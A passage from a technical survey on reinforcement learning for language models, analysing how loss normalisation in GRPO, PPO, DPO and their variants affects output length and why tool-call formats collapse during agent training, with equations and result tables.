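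When the model trained on correct answers alone, output length stayed about the same throughout. With GRPO, and with the method that included wrong answers, the model's wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer, while its correct answers lengthened only slightly. Samineni and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek was mistaken to credit the growth in length to self-reflection and similar skills. Training on correct answers alone kept outputs short, but the model reached only 54% accuracy on the puzzle, compared with 66% when training included wrong answers and 71% with GRPO.

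The Countdown results show that wrong answers matter, but not that division by length is the reason. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the two effects. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on only its correct answers or only its wrong ones, with and without the division. They tested each version on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, first with ample room to reason and then with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

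With the standard loss, the model trained on wrong answers lost 5.3 percentage points under the limit, and the model trained on correct answers lost 3.8. Without the division, they lost 4.9 and 3.7 points. Training on wrong answers left the model more dependent on long outputs in both cases, and removing the division narrowed the gap only slightly. These drops measure length indirectly and the differences are small, but they suggest that the division explains only part of the effect of training on wrong answers.

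### Other ways to count tokens

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, changes the same part of the loss in a different way. It adds up the terms for every token in the group and divides by the total number of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\big).$$

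Every token in the group now has the same weight. In the example, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets ten times the total penalty of a wrong answer of 100 tokens, whereas GRPO would give both the same total penalty.

*DAPO* changed GRPO's loss because very long outputs often contained gibberish and repeated words. Under the old loss, each of those tokens got only a tiny penalty, and both length and entropy rose in a way that *DAPO* calls unhealthy. Three earlier changes had raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 41%. The new loss raised it only to 42%, and a final change, to the choice of training questions, raised it to 50%. According to *DAPO*, the new loss mainly made training steadier and the growth in length healthier. Later work has adopted the recipe, including *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), which uses it as the default algorithm.

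So far, dividing by length has looked like a cause of longer outputs. In GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), a relative of GRPO, it makes them shorter. Its designers wanted more stable training for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. GSPO replaces the separate ratio for each token with a single ratio for the whole answer:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

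The exponent $1/|y_i|$ in GSPO brings the division by length back into the gradient. GSPO also drops a whole answer when its ratio moves too far, whereas GRPO drops only the individual tokens whose ratios do. The upper limit on the ratio, which restrains the reinforcement of correct answers, is usually looser than the lower limit, which restrains the penalty on wrong ones. More wrong answers than correct ones therefore drop out, and the balance that GRPO maintains between them is lost. Correct answers dominate what remains, and among those the loss favours the short ones.

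Liu, Yin and colleagues saw the difference when they trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. When only the loss changed, its outputs grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's term by its length, which cancels the division by length. The table shows average output length in tokens and accuracy on the 2024 AIME for models trained with the two losses.

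| Model | GSPO length | LUSPO length | GSPO accuracy | LUSPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Removing the bias made outputs 1.5 to 1.6 times as long, and the models became more accurate. Output length also depended on the training questions. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the image-reading model with GSPO on a broad set of science questions, its outputs got shorter. When they added mathematics problems that needed more complex reasoning, its outputs got longer, although the loss function was the same.

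Dr. GRPO and DAPO stopped dividing the loss by output length to restrain length, but *Ring-Zero* restored the division for the same purpose. In its comparison on a model with 104 billion parameters, outputs grew much longer when every token had equal weight, and stayed about the same length when each output's loss was divided by its length. *Ring-Zero* left out the division in the first stage of training, when the model still had to learn to write long chains of reasoning, and put it back in the second stage to keep them from growing further.

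These results could all follow from the fact that dividing by length reduces the influence of unusually long outputs, right or wrong. If most of those outputs are garbled, as *DAPO* describes, removing the division makes training discourage them more strongly, and length falls. If a model starts with short answers and its longer attempts are more often correct, removing the division reinforces those attempts more strongly, and length rises. The second case is plausible for Ring-Zero, which began from a base model that had not yet learned to reason at length. If this explanation is right, the same loss may shorten one model's outputs and lengthen another's, but none of these papers tests it.

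### How PPO can lengthen failing answers

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, traced the growth under PPO to the way it estimates advantages. With $V_t$ for the critic's estimate just before token $t$, the usual method, generalised advantage estimation, works from the changes in that estimate:

$$\hat{A}_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1}-V_t.$$

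Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, which is zero until the last token. The parameter $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1 and often 0.95, gives more weight to temporal-difference errors soon after a token than to later ones.

Suppose that the critic's estimate hardly changes from one token to the next. The only large prediction error, $R$, then comes at the end, when the reward arrives. A token $k$ places before the end gets an advantage of about $\lambda^k R$, so with $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 100 places from the end gets only 0.6% of $R$. The advantages sum to about $R/(1-\lambda)$, or $20R$, for any answer much longer than 20 tokens. If the code averages over the answer's $T$ tokens, the result is about $20R/T$. For a wrong answer with $R=-1$, the average penalty per token is about 0.2 at 100 tokens and 0.02 at 1,000.

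As in GRPO, long wrong answers are penalized lightly and short correct ones are reinforced most. With $\lambda = 1$, every token would get the full $R$ and the average wouldn't depend on length. But errors in the critic's estimates would build up over a long answer, and Fatemi and colleagues found that training became slower or less stable.

Fatemi and colleagues' argument relies on averaging over the answer's own length, which Liu, Chen and colleagues consider a programming mistake. Without this averaging, the total stays at about $20R$ for any long answer, and the preference for length disappears. The two groups thus partly describe the same problem, although Fatemi and colleagues present it as inherent in reinforcement learning.

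In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained on four olympiad problems that it had never solved. Every answer earned the same reward, −0.5, so the reward couldn't favour long answers over short ones. The outputs still grew longer, and the loss fell as they did. The growth is good evidence that something other than the reward caused it. The falling loss is weaker evidence, because the formula gives a longer failing answer a smaller loss, whatever made it longer.

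GRPO can also shorten answers, as it did on four olympiad problems. All the answers failed, so every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty still influenced the model. Its outputs quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because shorter outputs incur a smaller penalty.

Fatemi and colleagues also object to the explanation behind Dr. GRPO. They point out that a longer answer has a larger denominator but also more terms in the sum, so its total contribution needn't shrink. They propose that the token that ends the message matters more. When an answer is wrong, GRPO lowers the probability of the tokens in it, including the one that ended it, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point. But GRPO also lowers the probability of all the tokens that kept the answer going, so the argument doesn't establish that outputs get longer overall.

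### When longer reasoning helps

Reasoning may instead grow longer because longer reasoning helps models solve problems. A model that tries a second method or checks its arithmetic will solve more problems, and a reward for correct answers will reinforce the habit. Liu, Yin and colleagues take this view, and regard longer outputs as room to explore more ways of solving a problem. The gains in their table are consistent with this view, as is the early growth in length under Dr. GRPO, which came while the reward was rising.

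*Ring-Zero* also offers some support. In its last stage, the model learned to work within three different length limits. On the 2026 AIME, it scored 68.8% in the shortest mode, which used about 2,400 tokens on average, and 90.8% in the middle mode, which used about 8,100. The longest mode used about 20,800 tokens and scored 91.4%, so nearly all of the accuracy gain came from the first increase in length.

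Answers kept growing even on problems that the model could already solve, which is harder to explain as useful reasoning. The Ring-Zero team tracked this growth on simple questions that the model answered correctly at the first attempt, and they call it "length inertia". They also tried raising the output limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, which nearly doubled the average output but barely improved the reward. The model wrote longer answers to all kinds of problems, including ones that didn't need them.

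The team blames the loss that weights every token equally, because it gives long correct answers more total credit. But a question that the model always gets right produces no advantages, so rewards on that question can't have lengthened its answers. The model must have learned the habit largely from other questions. Both explanations remain possible, since a model could learn to reason at length on hard problems, where it helps, and then do the same on easy ones.

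Fatemi and colleagues report that on a standard set of mathematics problems, one small reasoning model averaged 3,518 tokens when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. They suggest that a model can get stuck in a way that generating more text won't fix. But hard problems could cause both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so the difference doesn't show that length causes errors.

Their training experiments are more informative. They trained the model on three small sets of competition problems, which it initially solved between 16% and 37.5% of the time. Under both PPO and GRPO, its outputs got shorter as its accuracy rose. They then used PPO to train the same reasoning model on just eight problems that it could sometimes solve. The table shows the results on mathematics tests and, in the last row, a science and engineering test.

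| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |

The model lost 1 to 3 percentage points on each of the mathematics tests and cut its output by roughly half or more. Its average accuracy rose only because of the large gain on the last test. Most of the tokens it dropped had therefore contributed little, although some were probably useful, since accuracy in mathematics fell slightly.

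Ring-Zero's results also suggest this. After the first stage of training, the team kept the shortest correct output for each question, had the model cut whatever it judged redundant, and fine-tuned the original base model on the shortened outputs. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 84.2% to 88.1%, even though the new model wrote much shorter outputs.

Fatemi and colleagues suggest a sequence that would explain why length and accuracy so often rise together. Early in training, the model fails often, and the loss makes its outputs longer. Some of these longer outputs happen to reach the right answer, and the reward then reinforces them. On this account, the extra length does help, but the loss produces it before there is any benefit to reinforce. This sequence is plausible for PPO code that averages over length, but less convincing for GRPO, where a group of answers that all fail provides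 no learning signal.

### Length in DPO

DPO has no sampled answers and no advantages, but its outputs also get longer, as Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT. Its loss compares a preferred and a rejected answer by their implicit rewards, and each implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

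DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer has more terms. If the policy makes every token of an answer 1% more likely than the reference model does, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the implicit reward is about 0.1 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.3 for one of 300. Length can therefore raise the implicit reward without a large change to any single token's probability. The update also grows with length, because DPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out.

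Summing over tokens can also lower the implicit reward of a long answer. If each token of a long rejected answer becomes 1% less likely, the answer's implicit reward falls about as much as it would rise if each token became 1% more likely. Training presumably lengthens answers because the preferred answers in the data tend to be slightly longer.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO can amplify a small length difference between preferred and rejected answers. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in a dataset of conversations with AI assistants, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a dataset of Reddit post summaries. After DPO on these datasets, a model with 2.8 billion parameters wrote answers about twice as long on average, and many were far longer than nearly anything in the data. Lowering $\beta$,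 which lets the policy move further from the reference model, made the answers longer.

Their remedy starts from the objective that DPO solves. They subtract a cost of $\alpha$ per token from the reward, so that the optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)-\alpha|y|}{\beta}\right).$$

Solving for the reward and putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula, just as in ordinary DPO, gives a loss with one extra term:

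$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\right).$$

The extra term changes how much the policy learns from each pair. At the start of training, when the policy still matches the reference model, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. Park and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.01$ for the conversations. With that value, a pair whose answers differ by 100 tokens starts with a weight of 0.27 under the new loss if people preferred the longer answer, and 0.73 if they preferred the shorter one. A preference for the longer answer counts for less because the answer's length already accounts for part of that preference.

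The length penalty kept answers much closer to their original length. With GPT-4 as judge, the win rate against the preferred answers in the data rose slightly for conversations and fell slightly for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Ordinary DPO can also produce shorter answers if $\beta$ is high, but then the policy learns less from the preferences. At equal length, the policy trained with a low $\beta$ and a length penalty won more often than this one, by nearly 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries. Park and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between answer length and the policy's distance from the reference model, so a policy can learn a good deal from people's preferences without writing much longer answers.

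SimPO, another variant of DPO, goes after the sum itself. It averages the log-probability over an answer's tokens and does without the reference model. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, use the same idea in one version of their own method, where the two answers' scores are

$$\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x),$$

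and the loss requires the first to exceed the second by a fixed margin. An answer can no longer raise its score just by having more tokens. But averaging also brings back the uneven weights of GRPO, because each token of a long rejected answer now gets a weaker push than each token of a short one.

Saeidi and colleagues write that summing encourages longer answers, and that a well-fitted policy doesn't need it to answer effectively. Their main method, TPO, still uses the sum. They report that TPO beat SimPO by up to 7.3 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding chat requests, and by up to 19.2 points on school mathematics problems, without making answers substantially longer.

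If so, the sum doesn't have to cause verbosity. But unlike DPO and SimPO, TPO also trains the model to imitate a third answer to every prompt, better than the other two. This difference could matter as much, and it probably helps keep the model's answers to a normal length. The results therefore show that a method can keep the sum and avoid most of the extra length, but they don't show how much of the growth in ordinary DPO comes from the sum.

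## How the output structure breaks down during training

Unlike verbosity, format collapse makes an answer unusable. A model that was calling tools correctly can stop producing any output that a program can read within about a hundred training updates. The best-documented cases involve agents, models that work through a task in several turns, calling a tool and reading its output each time. Researchers have proposed several causes, some for why the decline begins and others for why the model doesn't recover.

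### A collapse that training couldn't reverse

Dou's study of document reading shows both stages. Dou trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. The model could read numbered documents from a fixed pool for up to three turns before it answered. The 2-point penalty for broken tags also applied to answers the model gave without reading anything.

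The model first learned the format under ordinary GRPO and then lost it. The table compares this run with one that used Dou's remedy, an extra reward for each turn of reading. The answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer, and malformed answers score zero.

| Training step | Format violations, GRPO | Answer score, GRPO | Format violations, per-turn reward | Answer score, per-turn reward |
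|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1% | 0.252 | 59.1% | 0.252 |
| 50 | 21.1% | 0.430 | 31.5% | 0.429 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.033 | 4.4% | 0.432 |
| 150 | 100% | 0.000 | 6.6% | 0.471 |
| 200 | 100% | 0.000 | 12.3% | 0.518 |

The output structure disappeared in stages. At step 100, the GRPO model still read at least one document for 96% of the test questions, but 88% of its outputs had no tagged answer and 61% left a tag open. By step 150, it read no documents and wrote random tokens in several scripts.

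Simple arithmetic explains why the model never recovered. Dou's groups had only two answers. If both are malformed, the mean score is −2 and each advantage is

$$\hat{A}=\frac{-2-(-2)}{\mathrm{std}+\varepsilon}=\frac{0}{0+\varepsilon}=0,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The training log for step 200 shows an average score of exactly −2, zero advantage in every group and a policy loss of zero. Dou calls this zero-advantage lock-in. A harsher penalty wouldn't have helped, because two answers that both score −200 also have zero advantage.

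Larger groups would have delayed the lock-in, although no group size helps once every answer is malformed. At step 100, 90.5% of answers were malformed. If the risk is the same for every answer, both answers fail in 82% of groups of two, but all eight fail in only 45% of groups of eight, so more than half of the larger groups would still favour the correct format.

Lock-in doesn't explain how violations rose from 21% to 90%. By the same calculation, both answers were malformed in only about 4% of groups at step 50. In a third of groups, exactly one answer was malformed, and every such group pushed the model towards the correct format.

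Dou attributes the drift to the lack of feedback on the reading turns. This may explain why nothing stopped those turns from getting worse, but not what made them worse. The small groups may have contributed. In a group of two, GRPO's normalisation turns any difference in score into advantages of +1 and −1. A well-formed answer that scored 0.5 when the other scored 0.6 therefore got −1 on every token, including its closing tags, just as a malformed answer would. This adds a lot of noise to the training of the tags, but noise alone wouldn't consistently favour broken ones, so the start of the drift remains unexplained.

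### Why the KL penalty didn't restore the format

The KL penalty should have pulled the model back. When every advantage is zero, the only terms left in Dou's objective are the KL penalty, with a weight $\beta$ of 0.10, and a small bonus for entropy, with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.01. The policy that maximises these two terms is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/(\beta+\alpha)}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{0.91},$$

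which is the original model with slightly more randomness. The original model broke the format 59% of the time, but its well-formed answers would have been enough to restart learning.

Dou doesn't explain why the run failed to recover. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the policy's next-token probabilities with the original model's only in text that the policy has written. After a line of gibberish, the original model is unlikely to predict an answer tag either, so the comparison does little to restore the format. The penalty can still correct the first few tokens, which follow a clean prompt. But the learning rate was low, and at most 100 updates remained after the model had collapsed completely, so there may not have been enough time.

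*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, lists a collapse similar to the one in Dou's run, in which advantages fell to zero and only the KL gradient remained.

### Rewarding each turn

Dou's remedy, CIGPO, gives the model a reward whenever it reads a useful document. For turn $t$, the reward is

$$r_t=\log p_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid q,e_1,\dots,e_t)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid q,e_1,\dots,e_{t-1}),$$

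where $q$ is the question, $y^*$ is the correct answer and $e_1,\dots,e_t$ are the documents read so far. The reward is positive if the latest document makes the frozen reference model more confident in the correct answer. CIGPO normalises these rewards separately from the final scores. Two attempts can therefore both end with −2 and still have different advantages on their reading turns, so the model keeps learning.

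The run with this reward didn't collapse, and its answer score kept improving. However, format violations rose from 4.4% at step 100 to 12.3% at step 200, when training ended. A longer run might have collapsed, as GRPO did.

It isn't clear why the reward protected the format, since the reward depends only on which documents the model reads. Malformed attempts even earned a higher average reward (2.97) than well-formed attempts with wrong answers (2.10). Dou suggests that the variation in reward may matter more than what the reward measures. However, *What Broke & Why* reports that poorly calibrated per-turn rewards made a tool-calling agent up to 14 percentage points worse.

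The evidence comes from a single run of each method, on one model and one dataset. Training was unstable with both methods in preliminary tests on a smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Control tokens in the wrong places

Hao and colleagues trained two small models on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which an agent handles a user's requests over several rounds of tool calls. An attempt scored 1 if both its tool calls and the final state of the simulated system matched the solution, and 0 otherwise. There was no separate reward for format. The model that collapsed repeated a nearly empty message instead of writing gibberish.

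To follow the breakdown, the researchers sorted outputs into four states:

- A healthy tool call has matching opening and closing markers and valid content.
- A healthy response is ordinary text that ends properly and contains no tool markers.
- Polluted text contains stray or incomplete markers, such as a sentence that breaks off into an empty tool call.
- Collapsed output consists of markers with almost no other content.

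Early in training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct kept its tool calls and ordinary text apart. Then fragments of tool markers began to appear in ordinary sentences. Later, almost every output had collapsed. The reward dropped suddenly, and the KL divergence from the original model jumped and stayed high. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so it did little to limit the change.

Hao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made these control tokens far too likely. This describes the failure but doesn't explain why training favoured a message that completes no task. Empty messages may sometimes have counted as correct, though Hao and colleagues don't test this. In two of the three kinds of training task, a necessary tool or detail is missing at first, and the right response is to make no call. If an empty message passed at that point and the rest of the attempt succeeded, GRPO would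 have reinforced the empty message.

The collapsed model could still use tools when the prompt asked for a different notation, though training hadn't improved this skill. The researchers tested it on two versions of another benchmark, ACEBench. In the notation used during training, it scored 0%, compared with 31.6% for the untrained model. In ACEBench's own notation, it scored 24.75%, compared with 26%. The last two scores come entirely from single-step tasks, because both models scored zero on the multi-turn ones.

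### Mixing reinforcement learning with examples

Hao and colleagues tried five ways of adding correct examples or other guidance to the training:

- Fine-tuning first: the model imitates correct solutions before reinforcement learning begins.
- Inserted solutions: one of the eight attempts in each group is a correct solution instead of the model's own work.
- Hints: the model writes two of the eight attempts with a hint in the prompt, and the update then leaves the hint out.
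- Interleaved corrections: training alternates between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on correct solutions to tasks where every attempt failed.
- Interleaved reflections: the fine-tuning stages also include written analyses of the model's attempts, produced by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each final model completed. The ACEBench results are for Qwen2.5.

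| Training | BFCL-V3, Qwen2.5-1.5B | BFCL-V3, Qwen3-1.7B | ACEBench, training notation | ACEBench, new notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO only | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 24.75 |
| Fine-tuning only | 16.75 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning first, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Inserted solutions | 1.5 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 25.75 |
| Hints | 0.0 | 0.75 | 0.0 | 22.5 |
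| Interleaved corrections | 20.0 | 23.25 | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| Interleaved reflections | 25.75 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

Only the two interleaved methods worked well for both models. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO provides no training signal, but interleaved corrections do. Such groups must have been common, because the untrained Qwen2.5 model completed only 3.5% of tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, about three quarters of its groups of eight attempts would have contained no success.

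When the model's own seven attempts all fail, the inserted solution still scores 1, so the advantages aren't zero and the model has something to learn from. Yet both models ended up worse than before training, which shows that avoiding zero advantages isn't enough. Hao and colleagues point to the mismatch between the inserted text and what the model would have written. The KL divergence also rose much higher than in standard reinforcement learning.

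Fine-tuning initially failed on Qwen3, apparently for an avoidable reason. The reinforcement learning prompts included an empty reasoning block to switch off the model's reasoning, but the fine-tuning examples did not. Hao and colleagues blame the collapse mainly on this inconsistency.

Models trained with the interleaved methods scored only 8.75% and 12% in ACEBench's own notation, compared with 26% for the untrained model. Fine-tuning alone reduced the score to zero. Imitating examples in a single notation makes calls in that notation more reliable, but the model becomes much worse at using any other. Developers who know exactly which notation their product will use may accept this, but it's a serious weakness in a general assistant.

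### When failed attempts damage good tool calls

When an agent calls its tools correctly but gets the final answer wrong, GRPO penalises the whole attempt, including the correct calls. Three studies trace the start of the decline to this problem, each in a different way.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) works out when the penalties on tool calls outweigh the rewards. It studies a version of GRPO in which each attempt counts once per turn, so that advantages add up to zero across all the turns in a group. The total credit on tool-call tokens is then

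$$C_{\text{tool}}=\frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar{m}^{+}-\bar{m}^{-}\right),$$

where $M$ is the number of turns, $N$ the number of tokens and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. The terms $\bar{m}^{+}$ and $\bar{m}^{-}$ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and wrong attempts. The credit is negative whenever wrong attempts have more of these tokens per turn.

Suppose a correct attempt has two turns and 20 tool-call tokens, and a wrong one has four turns and 80 tool-call tokens. Their advantages are about +1.41 and −0.71, which sum to zero over the six turns. Over the tool-call tokens, however, they sum to 20 × 1.41 − 80 × 0.71, or about −28 before dividing by $N$. Training therefore discourages tool calls overall, even though some of them led to a correct answer.

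This imbalance appeared when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems by running code. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The model called its tool about as often as before, but fewer of its calls ran successfully.

Two features of training made the imbalance worse. After a failed call, the model tended to try again, which added more tool-call tokens to attempts that were already likely to fail. The loss gave every token equal weight, so long failed attempts had more influence than short successful ones. In 73.6% of batches, this weighting turned the total credit on tool calls from positive to negative.

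The remedy, TACA, adds the same amount to the advantages of all tool-call tokens for a question when their average is negative, bringing the average up to zero. It also compares attempts that used the tool with attempts that didn't, and keeps training the model on its own past calls from successful attempts. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 33.2%, compared with 28.6% for the standard method. Accuracy fell to 30.3% without the correction to the advantages, and removing either of the other parts lowered it by about as much.

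Negative credit is therefore probably part of the problem, but these comparisons measured accuracy and didn't test whether each part kept tool calls working. The explanation also fits Dou's run poorly, because that model was still reading documents for 96% of questions when most of its answer tags had disappeared.

### Falling confidence in correct answers

In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a decline that begins long before the reward falls. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, to answer questions using a search engine, and all four collapsed within 300 steps.

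GRPO should make correct attempts more likely. In the run that Deng and colleagues examined most closely, the probability of correct attempts hardly changed at first. From about step 60 to step 120, it fell slowly while the reward kept rising. The probability then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. The researchers call this stagnation and decline in probability lazy likelihood displacement.

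The problem arises because correct and wrong attempts often contain much of the same text. In one example, the model was asked who won the 2015 grand final of Australia's National Rugby League. In two attempts, it made almost identical searches and found the same documents. It answered "North Queensland Cowboys" in the first and "North Queensland" in the second, and the scoring program marked the second answer wrong. GRPO therefore encouraged the search in the first attempt and discouraged nearly the same search in the second.

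These updates don't necessarily cancel, even though the advantages in a group add up to zero, because the size of an update also depends on how likely each token was. If the model gave a token probability $p$, the update to that token's own score is proportional to $1-p$, so unlikely tokens get much larger updates than tokens with probability near 1. Later in training, wrong attempts were less likely than correct ones, so their updates tended to be larger. Because the model represents correct and wrong attempts similarly, those updates also lower the probability of the correct ones. As probabilities fall, the updates grow, which lowers the probabilities further.

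Deng and colleagues took model checkpoints from different points in training and applied a single GRPO update for one question at a time. With checkpoints from steps 120 to 140, the update made correct attempts less likely for more than half of the questions. By step 140, about 60% of wrong attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a correct attempt.

The output format breaks down as a result. When asked for the main character in *Green Eggs and Ham*, a late version of the model wrote a long passage of nonsense and failed to follow the search protocol. It made a valid search only after an automatic correction, and then gave a wrong answer.

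Their remedy, LLDS, adds a cost when an update makes good text less likely. It covers attempts with zero or positive advantage, and applies to each turn whose overall probability has fallen. Within such a turn, each token $y_k$ that became less likely adds

$$\max\big(0,\ \log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k)-\log\pi(y_k)\big)$$

to the loss. With a weight of 0.01, this postponed the collapse of one model from about step 200 to step 220. With a weight of 0.2, training remained stable for at least 500 steps. The same model's average score on seven question sets rose from 33.6% to 44.1%, even though the lower figure came from the best GRPO version before the collapse.

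LLDS has to act early. It also protects attempts with zero advantage, so it would help preserve malformed answers in a run like Dou's, where every answer in a group was malformed.

### Turns that accomplish nothing

*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng et al., 2025) attributes the breakdown to the text that tools return. Error messages and program output can look very different from the text a model learned from, and after reading them the model is more likely to choose improbable tokens. Those tokens become part of the context for the next turn, and the effect builds over successive turns until the model writes nonsense.

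PPO and GRPO limit how far an update can move a token's probability, but the limit has a gap. Suppose a token in a failed attempt has an advantage of −1, and other updates raise its probability from 0.0001 to 0.001. Its ratio is 10, and with $\epsilon = 0.2$ the objective takes

$$\min(10\times -1,\ 1.2\times -1)=-10.$$

The clipped value would have been −1.2, but the minimum picks the larger penalty. A few such tokens can produce enormous gradients.

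Xue and colleagues found a simple sign of trouble in void turns, which contain neither a complete block of code nor a final answer, often because the model ended its message too early. Hao's empty tool calls would also count as void turns. Xue and colleagues' remedy, SimpleTIR, leaves any attempt with a void turn out of the update.

The effect was large. The table shows the best accuracy on the 2024 AIME during the first 1,000 updates of training from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model.

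| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard multi-turn training | 20.8% |
| Leave out the least likely tokens | 23.3% |
| Leave out tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3% |
| Stop at a void turn, but train on the attempt | 26.1% |
| Leave out attempts with void turns | 50.5% |

Leaving out the improbable tokens themselves barely helped, which counts against the theory that they are the root cause. Xue and colleagues argue that the thresholds are hard to set and that training still penalises the good early turns in a failed attempt. The second point seems important, because SimpleTIR never penalises a void turn and trained stably, while Dou's model collapsed despite a large penalty for broken format.

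The gain may not carry over to other settings. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, SimpleTIR had slightly lower average accuracy than standard turn-level GRPO, with 27.5% versus 28.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 39.7% versus 39.9% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

The processes described by these three explanations could all occur in the same run. In each, failed attempts damage good behaviour that they happen to contain. If this damage eventually makes every answer in a group malformed, zero-advantage lock-in would then prevent recovery.

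### Rewards that tolerate broken calls

Flawed scoring sometimes causes the breakdown. In the training of *Maco-RL* (2026), a language model graded an agent's work and gave high scores to attempts that contained malformed tool calls. After a collapse that ended at step 97, the developers returned to step 70 and deducted 0.1 for each format error. They did not let the reward fall below zero, so format errors did not reduce the reward for an attempt that would have scored zero anyway.

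Training collapsed again at step 187. The developers returned to step 170 and changed the rule so that the first malformed call ended the attempt with a reward of zero. Training remained stable until step 270. The stricter rule may well be better, but the evidence is weak, because training was stable for only 100 steps under it, compared with 117 steps between the first restart and the next collapse.

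Training several agents together may make format breakdown more likely. *DualSQL* (2026), which trains agents to write database queries, reports more instability than with a single agent, including endless loops and misused format markers.

### The Echo Trap

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a collapse they call the Echo Trap, in which the model's reasoning becomes repetitive. They trained small models on simple games and a simulated shopping website. In early attempts at a game about choosing between two slot-machine arms, the model reasoned in varied ways about which arm was riskier. In later attempts, it repeated the same phrases.

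The Echo Trap differs from format collapse because a repetitive answer can still be well formed, but it can lead to the same deadlock. As attempts become more alike, so do their scores, and GRPO gets a weaker training signal. When a model was trained with PPO on the game *Frozen Lake*, the spread of rewards dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at about step 90. PPO lasted longer than GRPO in two other games, but GRPO was more stable in *Frozen Lake*, so PPO's critic doesn't reliably prevent collapse.

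StarPO-S is a remedy that trains only on the prompts whose attempts vary most in reward. In *Frozen Lake*, keeping the top 75% of prompts extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping the top 50% avoided the collapse. The method can't restore a model after lock-in, when attempts at the same prompt no longer vary in reward.

StarPO-S also removes the KL penalty, and Wang and colleagues found that this helped. Collapse has occurred with KL weights of 0.0001 in Hao's study, 0.001 in Deng's and 0.10 in Dou's. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a larger KL weight does not reliably prevent collapse.

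### What to watch during training

The proposed causes predict different warning signs.

| Proposed cause | Expected signs |
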